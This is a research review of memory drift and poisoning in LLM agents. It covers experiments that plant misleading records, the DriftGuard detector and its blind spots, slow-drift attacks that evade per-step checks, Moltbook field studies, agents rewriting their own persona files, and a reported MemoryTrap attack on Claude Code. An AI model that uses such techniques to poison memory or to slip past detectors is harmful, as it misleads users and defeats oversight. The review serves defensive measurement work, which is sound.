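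Comparing runs with and without feedback is safer, since both faced the same problems. By the third round, biased feedback had added 6.5 points in the advice tests, up from 5.5 in the second round, and 5.6 points in the tool tests, up from 2.6. This accumulation is real but modest, and with rates this close to 100% there was little room for more. Three rounds are too few to tell whether the effect would level off.

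Some of the misleading memories in Xie and colleagues' advice tests work only in combination. One kind splits correct information into pieces, omits its warnings and mixes in misleading records, so the agent must put several facts together to see the danger. In another kind, several apparent sources give the same flawed advice. A third turns a past success into a general habit. The overall rates pool all three kinds, so how much harm came from the combinations cannot be determined from them.

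The simple model, in which influences add up, doesn't hold for records of this kind. Suppose the coding agent has one note that approved drivers need no load test and another that lists driver X as approved. Either note alone may change nothing, but with both, the agent could release an untested service. A tester who plants one note at a time would find no effect and wrongly conclude that the memory is safe. To detect the combined effect, the tester has to plant all the notes together and then repeat the test with each one left out in turn.

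### A larger share of biased records

*Memory Contagion* (Liu, 2026), a single-author preprint, tests whether a memory with more biased records has a larger effect. One agent wrote four answers to each task, and a biased judge chose which to store. The judge preferred either longer answers or answers that cite authorities ("studies show"). A second agent then worked with these records, and Liu compared its behaviour with that of an agent whose records came from an unbiased judge.

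The preference for length carried over. When the program stored the answers unchanged, the distance between the two agents was 13.18 (95% confidence interval 9.05 to 21.10). When a model summarised the answers first, the distance fell to 2.03, which makes sense because summaries are short. Liu also varied the share of biased records, and the distance rose from 1.2 when 20% were biased to 9.7 when all were.

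Liu concludes from the first of these figures that there is no observed safe threshold. But a distance is never negative, so even two unbiased memories could produce a small positive value, and the paper gives no uncertainty for the 1.2. Also, the "dose" in this experiment is the makeup of a memory at one moment. Nobody exposed an agent repeatedly or let it save new records, so the rising curve cannot show whether influence grows over time.

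The result also seems to depend on the model. Only DeepSeek-Chat picked up the preference for length. The newer DeepSeek V4-Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both had a distance of exactly 0.00, although the Claude result comes from one run.

The figures for authority contradict each other. The abstract gives a distance of 11.45, and the table on shares of biased records has values from 2.1 to 23.0, but these all come from one exploratory run that Liu could not replicate. In 15 controlled runs, the distance was 0.00 every time. The controlled runs should take precedence, so the paper offers no reliable evidence that a preference for citing authorities spreads through memory.

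It isn't strong evidence of the opposite either. According to the appendix, candidate answers in preliminary runs on open-ended questions scored about the same however many authorities they cited. The judge may therefore have had no basis for selecting among answers, and the "biased" memory may have barely differed from the unbiased one.

The measure is also unclear. Liu defines it as a distance between distributions of judges' scores that lie between 0 and 1, so it could not exceed 1, yet the paper reports a result of 13.18 for length when comparing a fully biased memory with an unbiased one before any summarising. If the measure counts words instead, the second agent's answers changed by about 13 words, although the stored answers differed by only eight on average (298 against 290). Other parts of the paper give 9.7 and 6.82 for the same comparison. At most, the paper supports the claim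 that one older model imitated the length of its stored examples.

### Remembering whom to ask

Memory can also change which peers an agent listens to next. Chu, Joseph and colleagues (2026), in *Peer Memory Changes Who LLM Agents Consult Without a Detected Gain*, gave six agents one text passage each and asked them questions that needed only two of the six passages. Each question had three rounds, and in each round every agent chose a peer, read its answer and revised its own.

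A program made the choices using statistics on how well each agent had done after reading each peer, so this memory contains numbers and no text. After 40 questions, the researchers either kept or erased the statistics, then asked another 40. They repeated this 12 times per model.

Agents with the old statistics consulted peers who held a useful passage more often than agents that started afresh, by 4.9 percentage points with Qwen3-32B and 4.1 points with Gemma-4-31B, so the experience of the first 40 questions persisted. Its advantage did not clearly grow. Counting every choice of an agent with a useful passage, including when an agent chose itself, the lead with Qwen was 4.3 points in the first half of the new questions and 5.4 in the second. With Gemma, it shrank from 9.6 to 2.2 points. This doesn't necessarily mean that the old experience faded, because the agents that started afresh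 were also learning and may have caught up.

The final answers did not measurably improve. On the researchers' 0-to-100 accuracy score, the difference was −1.3 points for Qwen (95% confidence interval −3.2 to +0.6) and +0.2 points for Gemma (−0.6 to +1.0). With the old statistics, the Qwen agents read an answer better than their own in 20.9% of cases, compared with 18.7%, but they were no more likely to adopt what they read. Both the choice of peers and the final answers have to be measured to see that memory affected the first without measurably improving the second.

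With the smaller model Qwen3.5-9B, Chu and colleagues also moved the useful passages to different agents before the second set of questions. Old statistics then seemed to lower accuracy by 1.5 points, but the preplanned comparison was inconclusive. The program also learned from the correct answers after every revision, and deployed agents rarely have those answers.

The agent's choice of peers affects accumulation because it makes new influence depend on old influence. Suppose each unit of stored influence in favour of driver X leads the agent to consult X's advocates more, which adds another 0.05 units per session (an invented figure). In the model, this has the same effect as raising self-copying by 0.05. With a loss of 0.10 and self-copying of 0.08, influence that would have levelled off would instead grow without limit. The experiment does not show that this happens, since its peers were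 useful or useless and never tried to promote a view.

### Agreement that builds up by chance

Records in favour of one option can pile up even if nobody favoured it at first. Tanaka (2026) explains how in *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?*, using a game in which agents have to name an object. In one version, 24 GPT-4o agents chose among three names. No name had an advantage and no agent received a reward, but the group moved towards agreement, and different names won in different runs.

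In Tanaka's mathematical model, each agent has a probability of using each name. A speaker picks one name at random according to these probabilities, and the listener shifts towards it:

new probabilities = (1 − *α*) × old probabilities + *α* × name heard

Here *α* measures how strongly the listener adapts. Suppose *α* is 0.5 and the listener is equally likely to use "Cat" and "Dog". If it happens to hear "Cat", its probability of using "Cat" rises to 75%. It is then three times as likely to pass on "Cat" as "Dog", and the next listener will probably shift the same way. The agents come to agree only because each speaker has to pick one word. If speakers could transmit their full probabilities, agents that all started out undecided would stay undecided.

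Tanaka calls this memetic drift, after the random drift of genes in a population. This differs from drift in the sense of a lasting change in one agent's behaviour. The number of conversations it takes is roughly proportional to *N*² / *α*², where *N* is the number of agents. With *α* at 0.5, *N*² / *α*² is 256 for eight agents and 2.56 million for 800. Chance therefore acts slowly in a large group, and a weak preference can decide the outcome instead. When GPT-4o agents chose between "Cat" and "Dog", the winner varied from run to run with eight agents but was consistently "Cat" with 800.

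The same thing can happen inside one agent's memory. Suppose the coding agent has one note favouring driver X and one favouring driver Y. For each new service, it picks a driver with a probability equal to that driver's share of the notes, then saves a note favouring the driver it picked. This process is known as Pólya's urn. After ten services, every split from 0–10 to 10–0 is equally likely, so the chance that the agent has picked one driver at least eight times is 6 in 11, or about 55%. If the agent saved nothing and picked either driver with equal probability each time, the chance would be about 11%.

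A memory full of notes in favour of driver X is thus weak evidence that any peer promoted it. One run can't show whether a peer did, because when an agent copies its own notes, it strengthens an early chance preference as readily as a reviewer's advice. Over many runs from the same starting memory, chance alone favours drivers X and Y equally often, while a reviewer's advice to use X makes the agent favour X more often.

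## Measuring whether behaviour has drifted because of memory

Counting the notes in favour of driver X doesn't show how the coding agent now behaves. Suppose that after three months of working beside other agents, it seems to take more risks, such as releasing services without a load test. The other agents' advice may be the reason, but the tasks may also have changed, somebody may have edited the project files, or the agent may have noted from its own work that load tests rarely find anything. To separate these explanations, a tester gives the same tasks to copies of the agent that differ only in their memory.

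### Five versions of the test

Each row of the table is one arm, meaning one version of the test. All arms use the same weights, instructions and tools.

| Memory in this arm | Result to look for | Explanation that this result rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Full memory | The rate of risky choices, as a reference | None by itself |
| Peer-derived records removed | Fewer risky choices than with full memory | The model, the tasks and the other records account for all the risk-taking |
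| Peer-derived records replaced by neutral ones of the same length | Fewer risky choices than with full memory | Any extra text of that length would have had the same effect |
| Empty memory | Fewer risky choices than with full memory | The model takes these risks whatever its memory contains |
| Full memory, copied to a fresh agent with clean surroundings | As many risky choices as the first agent | The cause lies in the first agent's project files, reminders or unfinished conversations |

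The arm with neutral records is necessary because removing a record also shortens the context and lets other records take its place in the search results. The change in search results can matter a great deal, as Sunil and colleagues found when a few legitimate records kept planted ones from being returned. The rest of the store therefore has to stay the same in every arm except the empty one. The neutral records should also cover the same topics as the peer's records, because a neutral record that no search returns has the same effect as a deleted one.

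A test that removes the peer's records can underestimate the peer's influence, because the notes the agent wrote after following the advice stay in memory. To measure the whole effect, the tester needs to compare the agent with a copy that did the same work but never received the advice. Yang and colleagues' poisoning tests suit this comparison because the attacker alters a tool result, but not the agent's instructions, the user's requests, the memory program or later tool results. Any later effect therefore has to arise from that one change.

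### Fifty agents in ten identical worlds

Two copies of an agent can also drift apart by chance, and comparing a single pair doesn't show by how much. Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026) measured this in a simulated social world in *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*. Fifty agents, all running on the model Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, could post publicly, send private messages and join group chats. Each had a fixed persona but no assigned goal, and wrote its own memory, which started empty. The researchers ran the simulation ten times from the same starting point, for about 700 hours in total.

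At eleven checkpoints over 65 hours, the researchers froze a copy of every agent and tested the copies outside the world. Testing copies matters because an agent that remembers a test question may behave differently afterwards.

In every world, most agents stopped talking to each other, but a few pairs kept going. A pair counted as lasting if it stayed in contact for at least seven hours in a row. Twenty-three pairs lasted in four or more of the ten worlds, compared with about 12 expected from how sociable each agent was. But of the 544 pairs that lasted in at least one world, 370 lasted in only one. An agent's main contacts in a single run are therefore largely a matter of luck, and so is much of the advice it could have stored. In ten further worlds with the model Llama 4 Scout, there were no more repeated pairs than expected.

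Most of the network statistics were steadier. The paper calls 32 of 37 measures stable, but its criterion is lenient. A measure counts as stable if its standard deviation across worlds is less than 71% of its average.

### Swapping memories and personas

To test how memory affects behaviour, Alisch and colleagues added a 51st agent with a strongly authoritarian persona to a separate world. They gave this agent's memory to copies of twenty ordinary agents, which kept their own personas. They also combined the authoritarian persona with each ordinary agent's memory. Every copy then completed 40 test tasks, which yielded 105 measures of personality and behaviour. On the scale in the table, 0 is the centre of the ordinary group and 1 is the authoritarian agent's most extreme result.

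| Persona | Memory | Average distance from the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 0.19 |
| Ordinary | Authoritarian | 0.60 |
| Authoritarian | Ordinary | 0.57 |
| Authoritarian | Authoritarian | 0.90 |

The paper reports that both swaps move the recipient about 60% of the way to the donor, which fits the positions on this scale. If the two unmodified groups are used as endpoints instead, the memory swap covers 59% of the gap and the persona swap 53%. The memory swap had the larger effect in 15 of the 20 pairs, but the difference is small (p = 0.02).

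These percentages add up to more than 100, so they don't divide the behaviour into a part due to memory and a part due to persona. The scale also measures only how far a copy is from the centre, so a copy could move away from the ordinary group without coming to resemble the authoritarian agent. The researchers' map of the test results makes that less likely, because it places the swapped copies between the two groups.

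The result is good evidence that memory can carry a broad disposition and not just single facts. Replacing the notes moved the agents more than halfway towards the donor's behaviour, even though their weights and persona stayed the same. But all twenty pairs used the same world, the same model and the same extreme donor. Notes from a donor with a milder persona might have a much weaker effect.

The researchers also made swaps inside a running world. An ordinary agent that received the authoritarian agent's memory took no action on any platform in 24 hours, while its unmodified copy took 49 actions. But the researchers moved the conversation history along with the notes, which weakens the result as evidence about memory. An agent that had been reset would have only the notes, whereas this one could also read a transcript of the authoritarian agent, which had already gone silent before the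 swap.

None of these swaps isolates the influence of peers. A full memory contains what other agents said, but also what its owner did, noticed and thought worth saving. An authoritarian agent would probably write authoritarian notes about any conversation, even with agents that never tried to persuade it. The swap therefore gives the recipient part of the donor's persona along with the donor's experiences.

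The ten worlds would allow a cleaner test. A tester could give one agent, in turn, the memories that its copies wrote in the different worlds. Because the persona and weights would stay the same, differences in behaviour beyond the usual randomness would come from what happened in each world, where everything an agent hears comes from other agents. To find one peer's influence, the tester would then replace the notes that derive from that peer with neutral ones.

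### DriftGuard: one record at a time

Comparing whole memories does not identify which record changed the agent's behaviour. In *DriftGuard*, Pan, Chen and colleagues (2026) try to find that record by replaying tasks. They use "memory drift" for any case where a misleading record diverts the agent during a task, which is narrower than a lasting change across tasks.

Just before the agent acts, the program saves the state of the task, then runs the agent twice from that point with the same tools, history and random seed. The first run uses the retrieved records as they are. For the second, a language model rewrites one record to remove only what looks harmful. The program then checks whether the agent's next action changed, whether an attack that succeeded in the first run failed in the second, whether a rule violation disappeared, and whether a task that failed in the first run succeeded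 in the second. It repeats the pair of runs three times and takes the majority answer for each check.

With four retrieved records, this requires four extra continuations at every action, each repeated three times, which is too slow for an agent in use. Pan and colleagues therefore trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to predict the four answers from what is known before the action. The program flags a record if any of the four predicted probabilities reaches a threshold.

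The table gives results for an agent running on GPT-5.6 Luna, using records from three of the poisoning experiments described earlier. The score measures how well a method ranks the records that divert the agent above the others. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores the proportion of records that divert the agent, which is small here.

| Source of the records | Random ranking | Best general-purpose model (Claude Opus 5 with examples) | DriftGuard | Harmful records caught at 10% false alarms |
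|---|---|---|---|---|
| MINJA | 0.064 | 0.369 | 0.499 | 66.8% |
| AgentPoison | 0.106 | 0.477 | 0.614 | 72.6% |
| MPBench | 0.041 | 0.130 | 0.242 | 55.2% |

DriftGuard is better than the alternatives but far from reliable, especially on MPBench. Of 1,000 records retrieved on MPBench, about 41 would divert the agent. At a 10% false-alarm rate, DriftGuard would catch 23 of them and flag 96 harmless records, so about four out of five flagged records would be harmless. The training and test records also came from the same benchmarks, which may make the task easier than detecting an unfamiliar attack.

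Without the task history, the score on MPBench fell from 0.242 to 0.142, and with a shuffled history it fell to 0.095. The same record can be harmless at one step and harmful at another, so reading the memory file alone is a poor way to find which record caused the harm.

The method misses some kinds of influence, and these matter more for ordinary peers than for attackers. If two notes recommend driver X and either is enough to persuade the agent, neutralising only one doesn't change the agent's behaviour, so the method detects no influence from either. Influence that has accumulated over many exposures is often redundant in this way. The remedy is to neutralise all the records from one peer together.

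Majority voting also hides weak effects. If a record changes the agent's action in 40% of replays, it changes it in at least two of three replays only 35% of the time. If it changes the action in 4% of replays, that happens about once in 200 sets of three. Yet many such records, or one that the agent reads every day, could noticeably change its behaviour over a year.

Finally, the rewriting step is meant to remove harmful content. Honest advice from a peer may make the agent less careful without containing anything harmful, so a tester who wants to measure the effect of such advice has to replace the whole record with a neutral one.

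### How many tasks a test needs

Suppose the tester gives 200 tasks to each of two arms. The agent makes a risky choice in 48 of them (24%) with full memory and in 40 (20%) with the peer records removed. The difference is 4 percentage points. If the arms are independent, its standard error is

√(0.24 × 0.76 / 200 + 0.20 × 0.80 / 200) ≈ 0.041

or about 4 points. The 95% confidence interval runs from −4 to +12 points, so the test is compatible with no influence, with a slight protective effect and with an increase of more than half.

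If the true difference is 4 points, a test of this size has only a 16% chance of finding it at the usual 5% significance level. Testers commonly aim for 80%, which they call 80% power. The number of tasks this takes in each arm is

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.24 × 0.76 + 0.20 × 0.80) / 0.04² ≈ 1,680

or about 1,700. The figure 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the desired power.

Giving both arms the same tasks and comparing the outcomes task by task can reduce this number considerably. On some tasks, the agent makes the same choice, risky or safe, with either memory. These tasks add noise when the arms are independent, but they cancel out in a paired comparison. The paired result depends on how many tasks have different outcomes in the two arms.

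| Tasks with different outcomes | Standard error with 200 tasks | Tasks needed for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 34% (as if the arms were independent) | 4.1 points | 1,680 |
| 20% | 3.1 points | 970 |
| 8% | 2.0 points | 385 |

In the bottom row, 12 of the 200 tasks would be risky only with full memory, and 4 would be risky only without the peer records. This is still borderline evidence. If each of those 16 tasks were equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would occur about 8% of the time. Pairing also helps less if the model's answers vary a lot between runs of the same task. Running each task several times in each arm and averaging the results reduces the effect of that variation.

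Testing one memory on more tasks makes the estimate more precise for that memory only. To estimate what would happen to another agent that had met the same peers, the tester needs several separate histories. Checkpoints from one history resemble each other, so when Alisch and colleagues compared memory with persona across twenty pairs, they averaged the checkpoints and counted each pair once. In their original pair, ten checkpoints carried about as much information as 6.7 independent ones.

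### Changes too slow for a single check

A test right after exposure may come too early to detect drift. In an article that Stuff republished from The Conversation, a University of Regina computer scientist describes a study, done with Hadis Karimipour of the University of Calgary, of 2,614 simulated attack sequences against agents with memory. The attacks were of four types: chain poisoning, policy rewriting, backdoor triggering and slow drift. Evaluations that looked only at individual steps could miss slow drift and backdoor attacks, whose effects appeared in later interactions. Some attacks also looked more worrying at one stage and less so at the next before they took effect.

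The article gives no detection rates and doesn't name the models, so it supports the general point but not an estimate of how often slow drift goes unnoticed.

A check that compares each session only with the previous one can miss gradual drift. Suppose an alarm goes off when the share of risky choices rises by 5 percentage points from one session to the next. If an agent's share rises by 1 point per session, it never triggers the alarm, even though the share goes from 20% to 40% after 20 sessions. The tester should therefore compare each session with a fixed starting point, and preferably also with a copy of the agent that has run for just as long without exposure to other agents, because an agent's own experience may also change its behaviour.

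The test tasks also have to stay the same, so that changes in an agent's daily work aren't mistaken for effects of memory. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) repeats a fixed set of test requests on office assistants with eight kinds of memory, varying how much history the agent has accumulated. Safety violations due to memory became more frequent as the history grew, and this also happened in agents similar to OpenClaw.

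Repeated testing raises the risk of false alarms. With eleven independent tests at the 5% level, the chance that at least one is significant by luck is 1 − 0.95^11, or about 43%. To avoid this, the tester can decide in advance which test will count, or require the difference to appear in several tests in a row after the peers have stopped giving advice. The second rule also fits the definition of drift as a lasting change.

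### Facts, recommendations, procedures and values

An agent may make a riskier choice because its beliefs about the facts have changed, not because it has become more willing to take risks. For example, even a very cautious agent may skip a load test on driver X if its notes falsely record that the driver passed. The table separates four kinds of change and lists the studies that come closest to measuring each.

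| What changed | Example | Studies that measure it |
|---|---|---|
| A fact | The agent believes that driver X passed a load test | The network experiment with invented claims; the HEARTBEAT questions about an invented paper |
| A recommendation | The agent recommends driver X | The same network experiment, when agents recommended the invented item; the HEARTBEAT questions about software and finance |
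| A procedure | The agent releases services without a load test | Yang and colleagues; Pulipaka and colleagues, for tool use; Xiong and colleagues |
| A value | The agent accepts more risk to save time, whatever the task | Alisch and colleagues, in part |

Two more tests help tell these apart. The tester can state the correct fact in the task itself, for example that nobody has load-tested driver X. If the difference between the arms disappears, the memory had changed a belief. If the difference remains, the tester can move to tasks unrelated to databases, such as deleting old files or booking travel. An agent that only learned a habit about load tests should behave normally on those tasks.

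A tester who finds no effect on unrelated tasks should check whether the record was in the context, since a search for travel bookings won't return a note about driver X.

*Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* is the closest existing test of values on unrelated tasks. It examines whether dispositions stored in memory, such as risk tolerance, impatience or attention to cost, affect tool calls in situations where those dispositions don't apply. The benchmark has 105 scenarios from seven professional fields. Biased memories skewed the tool calls of seven leading models, including models with extended reasoning.

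That is evidence that a stored disposition can affect behaviour on subjects it wasn't about, but it doesn't show that peers change an agent's values. An automated adversarial process generated the scenarios, so they probably overstate how often this happens in ordinary work. In an assistant that remembers its user, a note about risk tolerance may also describe the user rather than the agent. The agent would then be making a factual mistake about what the user wants, rather than showing a change in its own values.

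In the study by Alisch and colleagues, agents wrote their memories while living among peers, and the later tests were separate from those conversations. But the researchers swapped whole memories and chose a donor with an extreme persona. Neither study lets ordinary peers advise an agent, then removes the records of those peers and compares the agent's values on unrelated tasks.

### Wording and model judges

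The wording of a test task affects which records the agent retrieves. "Which database driver should we use?" resembles a note about driver X much more closely than "Set up the billing service" does, so the direct question may produce a large effect that rarely appears in real work. The tester should include ordinary tasks that never mention the subject, use several wordings of each question, and give every wording to every arm. If the effect appears with only one wording, even many tasks with that wording are weak evidence that the effect is general.

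When another model judges whether a choice was risky, its mistakes usually make a real difference look smaller. If the judge recognises 90% of risky choices and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones, true rates of 24% and 20% appear as 29.2% and 26.0%. The difference shrinks from 4 percentage points to 3.2, and with independent arms the tester would need about 3,060 tasks per arm to detect it, instead of 1,680.

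Mistakes that differ between the arms are worse, because they can produce a difference where none exists. An agent with full memory may explain its choices by citing earlier advice, and the judge may be more likely to flag such answers even when they are safe. If the true rate is 20% in both arms but the judge wrongly flags 15% of the safe answers in one arm and 10% in the other, the result is a false difference of 4 percentage points. Adding more tasks would not remove this difference and would make it look more convincing.

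Hiding the arm from the judge isn't enough if the answers reveal it. The tester can have people check a random sample from each arm and compare the judge's error rates between arms. Counting something that needs little judgment, such as whether the agent ran the load test, is better still. Pan and colleagues compare actions in a similar way. A model puts each action into a fixed format, and a program then checks whether the tool, its settings or the order of steps differs.

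## Comparing the experiments with agents in use

In the experiments described so far, researchers either controlled what the agents read or could inspect what the agents stored. Most of the public evidence on agents in ordinary use comes from Moltbook, the social network for AI agents that HEARTBEAT copied for its tests. Agents on Moltbook regularly read one another's posts, so any lasting influence from peers might show up there.

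### How agents join Moltbook and how often they read it

Moltbook's agents run mainly on OpenClaw. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar et al., 2026) describes how they come to visit the site. An agent uses Moltbook through a skill, which here is a text file of instructions from the platform. One instruction is to add an entry to HEARTBEAT.md. From then on, the agent regularly downloads a checklist from Moltbook's server and follows it. The agent looks at its feed and may comment or post. On February 5, 2026, Moltbook shortened the interval between visits from four hours to 30 minutes, which raised scheduled visits from 6 to 48 a day.

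Joining Moltbook therefore leaves a lasting record in the agent's private files, and that record brings new outside text into the context at every visit. This influence comes from the platform, not from a peer. Moltbook can also change it without changing the agent's memory, by editing the checklist on its server.

Changes to the platform's instructions had visible effects. On February 8, Moltbook limited what agents could do on their first day, and the average number of first-day actions fell from 32.9 to 4.0. On February 14, it banned cryptocurrency promotion in its largest community, and cryptocurrency posts there fell from 24,055 to 4,167 a day. Posting declined overall, so their share of the community's posts fell only from 40.5% to 35.7%. Agents mostly ignored softer guidance, such as a request to upvote good posts, until it became a step in the checklist. These are before-and-after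 comparisons without a control group, and a hard limit reduces activity whether or not the agents learn anything.

### Little sign that agents adapt to one another

In *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) looked for adaptation in 290,251 posts that 38,830 agents made on Moltbook from its launch to February 8. They used an embedding model to measure how similar the posts were in content.

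| Question | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Do agents drift? | The first and second halves of each agent's posts, for agents with at least ten | Mostly modest changes, in no common direction and not towards the average Moltbook post |
| Do votes change what they write? | An agent's next ten posts with the highest- and lowest-rated of its previous ten | About the same as when the researchers shuffled the votes |
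| Do they become more like what they comment on? | Twenty posts before and twenty after a comment, each compared with the post that received the comment | About the same as for a random post from that day |

The researchers call this "profound individual inertia". They suggest that an agent's posts follow from its model or initial prompt, not its contact with other agents.

The votes test is useful because shuffling the votes shows what the result would look like if votes had no effect. But the method is better at detecting a change of topic than a change of opinion. A post that recommends driver X and one that recommends driver Y would look almost the same. Averaging also hides small effects. If one of the next twenty posts became more similar to the other agent's post by 0.3, the average would rise by only 0.015. The votes may also carry little information, since 53.9% of posts in Zerhoudi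 and colleagues' larger dataset had no upvotes. In many groups of ten, the best and worst posts may have had nearly the same score.

Li and colleagues also published 45 posts asking agents to name influential accounts or notable posts. Only 15 received comments, and only one received valid recommendations. They conclude that the agents lack a shared social memory. The 30 posts without comments are weak evidence for this, because agents that never saw the question or chose not to answer may still remember other agents.

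The study by Zerhoudi and colleagues covers 1,312,238 posts and 6.7 million comments over 40 days. In 91.4% of threads with comments, the author of the post never joined the discussion, and in 85.6%, no comment received a reply. A classifier found no argumentative connection in 64.6% of the message pairs it examined. Only 3.3% of the links between agents were mutual.

These figures show that conversation on Moltbook is shallow, but agents can be influenced without conversing. In the HEARTBEAT experiments, reading a thread was enough to mislead an agent. Slow changes also had little time to appear, because 92.7% of the agents with at least five posts or comments had stopped being active more than two days before the data ended.

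### How many of the posts came from people

A person can tell an agent what to post, so a change in an account's posts may reflect its owner's wishes. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026, a different Li from the inertia study) tried to estimate how common such prompting was from 226,938 posts by 55,932 agents over 14 days. Li assumed that an agent on a heartbeat schedule posts at regular intervals and that human prompting makes the intervals irregular. Among the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% looked autonomous, 54.8% looked human-influenced, and the rest were unclear.

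The 54.8% may be too high, because an agent can post irregularly without human prompting. Li divides the standard deviation of the intervals between an agent's posts by their average, and classifies the agent as human-influenced if the result exceeds 1. But Moltbook changed its schedule during the study, and an agent that posted every four hours for five days and then every 30 minutes for five days would score about 1.24 without any human prompting. Zerhoudi and colleagues also found irregular timing in 99 of the 100 most active long-lasting agents they examined, yet many of those agents acted several times a minute, which suggests automation.

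Li also reports that human influence fades quickly along a chain of replies, with a half-life of 0.58 steps, an estimate based on message length. In threads that Li attributes to human prompting, average message length fell from 119 words in the first post to 65 in direct replies and 16 in replies to those. Shorter replies don't show that the agents had stopped believing what they read.

The study is a reason to be careful with every other result from Moltbook, because an account's history may mix the agent's own choices with its owner's instructions. It doesn't establish how many agents had human help.

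### Persona files and models

The case for inertia is easier to accept if something else explains the agents' behaviour. Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, tested the persona file and the model directly by running thirteen OpenClaw agents on Moltbook for a week. One had the default set-up. Four had different SOUL.md files, four had different models, and four had different operating rules. (The paper credits the inertia finding to *The Moltbook Illusion*, but it comes from the study by Li, Li and Zhou.)

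The average message ranged from 9 to 261 words across personas and from 96 to 216 words across models. Phrases that signal disagreement, such as "however" or "I disagree", appeared 3 to 33 times per hundred sentences across personas and 14 to 20 times across models. Because the researchers changed the personas and models themselves, these results are much stronger evidence of cause and effect than a comparison of existing accounts.

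Some of the difference between personas came from the test's design. The researchers chose very different characters, including one told to speak rarely, and used the prompt for each visit to instruct these agents to follow their SOUL.md personality. Each condition also had only one agent. More importantly, the researchers didn't vary what other agents said, so the study shows that a persona can have a large effect, but not that it has a larger effect than peers do. In the memory swaps by Alisch and colleagues, giving an agent another agent's memory changed its behaviour about as much as giving it another agent's persona.

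A persona file can also carry peer influence if a conversation leads the agent to rewrite it. Wilson and colleagues, citing a 2026 account by Shambaugh, point to documented cases in which agents edited their own SOUL.md and their personalities drifted, sometimes towards hostility. To prevent this, Wilson and colleagues denied their own agents write access to the file. These cases show that an agent's persona can change, but they don't by themselves show that a peer caused the change.

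Public profiles are a poor substitute for these files. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 97.9% of agents never posted in a community that matched their profile. This doesn't contradict the persona experiment, because a profile is not a copy of SOUL.md, and a persona may affect how an agent writes more than where it posts.

### Signs that agents do respond

*MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found more change than the inertia study did. Its dataset covers 148,335 agents in Moltbook's first month. For 9,214 of them, it compared the agent's public description with its posts from before and after its most upvoted post. After that post, 71.0% of the agents wrote posts less similar to their descriptions, and average similarity fell from 0.345 to 0.256. The paper concludes that social rewards cause agents to drift away from their stated personas.

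The upvotes may not have caused this drop. Similarity to the description also fell among agents in general over the first week, from 0.509 to 0.476 on a related measure that includes comments. Automated posts for trading a token made up 57.2% of all posts in the dataset and 96.0% of those on February 9. Unless the researchers excluded these posts, any agent that started trading the token would seem to abandon its persona, regardless of its upvotes.

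The two studies' observations can both be correct, because agents' posts may change over time without becoming more like the posts that earned upvotes. The inertia study is the better test of whether votes cause the change, because it includes the shuffled comparison.

Feng and colleagues also found that agents react to what they read. Of 886 posts that discussed the token trading, 305 complained about it, and some of these complaints came from communities that had received no trading posts. But an agent can read its feed and complain within one session, so the complaints don't require memory.

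Moltbook also contains plenty of advice that could have a lasting effect. *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* (Manik and Wang, 2026) examined 39,026 posts and 5,712 comments in a dataset of 14,490 agents. It classified 18.4% of the posts as likely to prompt action because they contained words such as "run", "should" or "steps". The count doesn't measure whether the advice was dangerous, and the researchers could not see whether any agent followed it. These posts received more warnings in reply than other posts did. This may protect some readers, since comments expressing doubt made the HEARTBEAT agents much less likely to believe a post.

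Suppose an agent visits 48 times a day and reads ten posts each time (ten is an assumed number). If 18.4% of them were posts of this kind, it would read about 88 such posts a day. In the HEARTBEAT experiments, no agent saved the false claim unless the user asked it to save something. But if this agent saved a peer's claim without being asked in one visit out of a hundred, it would gain a new record about every two days. At that rate, an experiment with 45 runs would have a 64% chance of recording no such saves.

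### Why posts cannot settle the question

The studies of Moltbook disagree about whether its agents have memory. Li and colleagues say they do, while Zerhoudi and colleagues describe them as having no persistent memory across sessions. OpenClaw's design supports the first description, but an agent may still save nothing from Moltbook.

Li, Han and Zhang (2026) explain in *Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?* why outsiders can't check this. The persona and memory files are on the owners' machines, where Moltbook can't access them, and there is no practical way to log which posts an agent has read. Of the four links from reading to action, researchers can see only the last, and only when the action is a post, comment or vote.

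One study used data on 175,021 agents to predict which new communities an agent would join. The popularity of communities and the overlap between their members were better predictors than several methods that model each agent's preferences, and public descriptions didn't improve the predictions. This fits the idea that agents have weak lasting preferences, but an agent's choice of community is weak evidence of which database driver it would recommend to its owner.

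The same public posts can come from very different histories:

| What happens inside the agent | What its posts show |
|---|---|
| It saves a peer's advice but uses it only in its owner's projects | No change, although the influence lasts |
| It saves nothing, but reads similar posts at every visit and repeats them | A lasting change, although nothing from the peers is in its memory |
| Its owner edits SOUL.md or switches to another model | A lasting change that no peer caused |
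| It saves a peer's advice and follows it in later posts | A lasting change caused by stored influence |

The inertia finding is therefore evidence against a large, general shift in what agents post about, but only weak evidence against lasting influence on particular facts, recommendations or procedures. A change in an agent's posts also doesn't show that its memory caused the change.

Researchers could learn more from a few hundred agents whose owners volunteer their files and logs than from another million posts. They could choose half the agents at random to stop visiting Moltbook for a month, then compare the two groups using the memory tests described earlier.

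### Attempts to plant memories in products

Evidence about commercial assistants has a different weakness, because attempts to plant a memory are easier to find than their effects. In February 2026, Microsoft reported attempts to plant recommendations in the memories of AI assistants, which shows that people outside research laboratories are trying the technique. Showing lasting influence would also require evidence that an assistant stored a recommendation and repeated it in a later conversation.

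The number of attempts is also a poor estimate of how many succeed, because success depends heavily on the agent system, as Dash and colleagues found when they compared OpenClaw with Hermes.

MemoryTrap, a method of compromising Claude Code's memory, comes closer to showing an effect in a product. In Help Net Security's interview *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users*, Cisco security researcher Idan Habler says that attacker-controlled content reached the agent's persistent memory and other instructions it trusted, where it could shape later behaviour. Claude Code no longer has the flaw.

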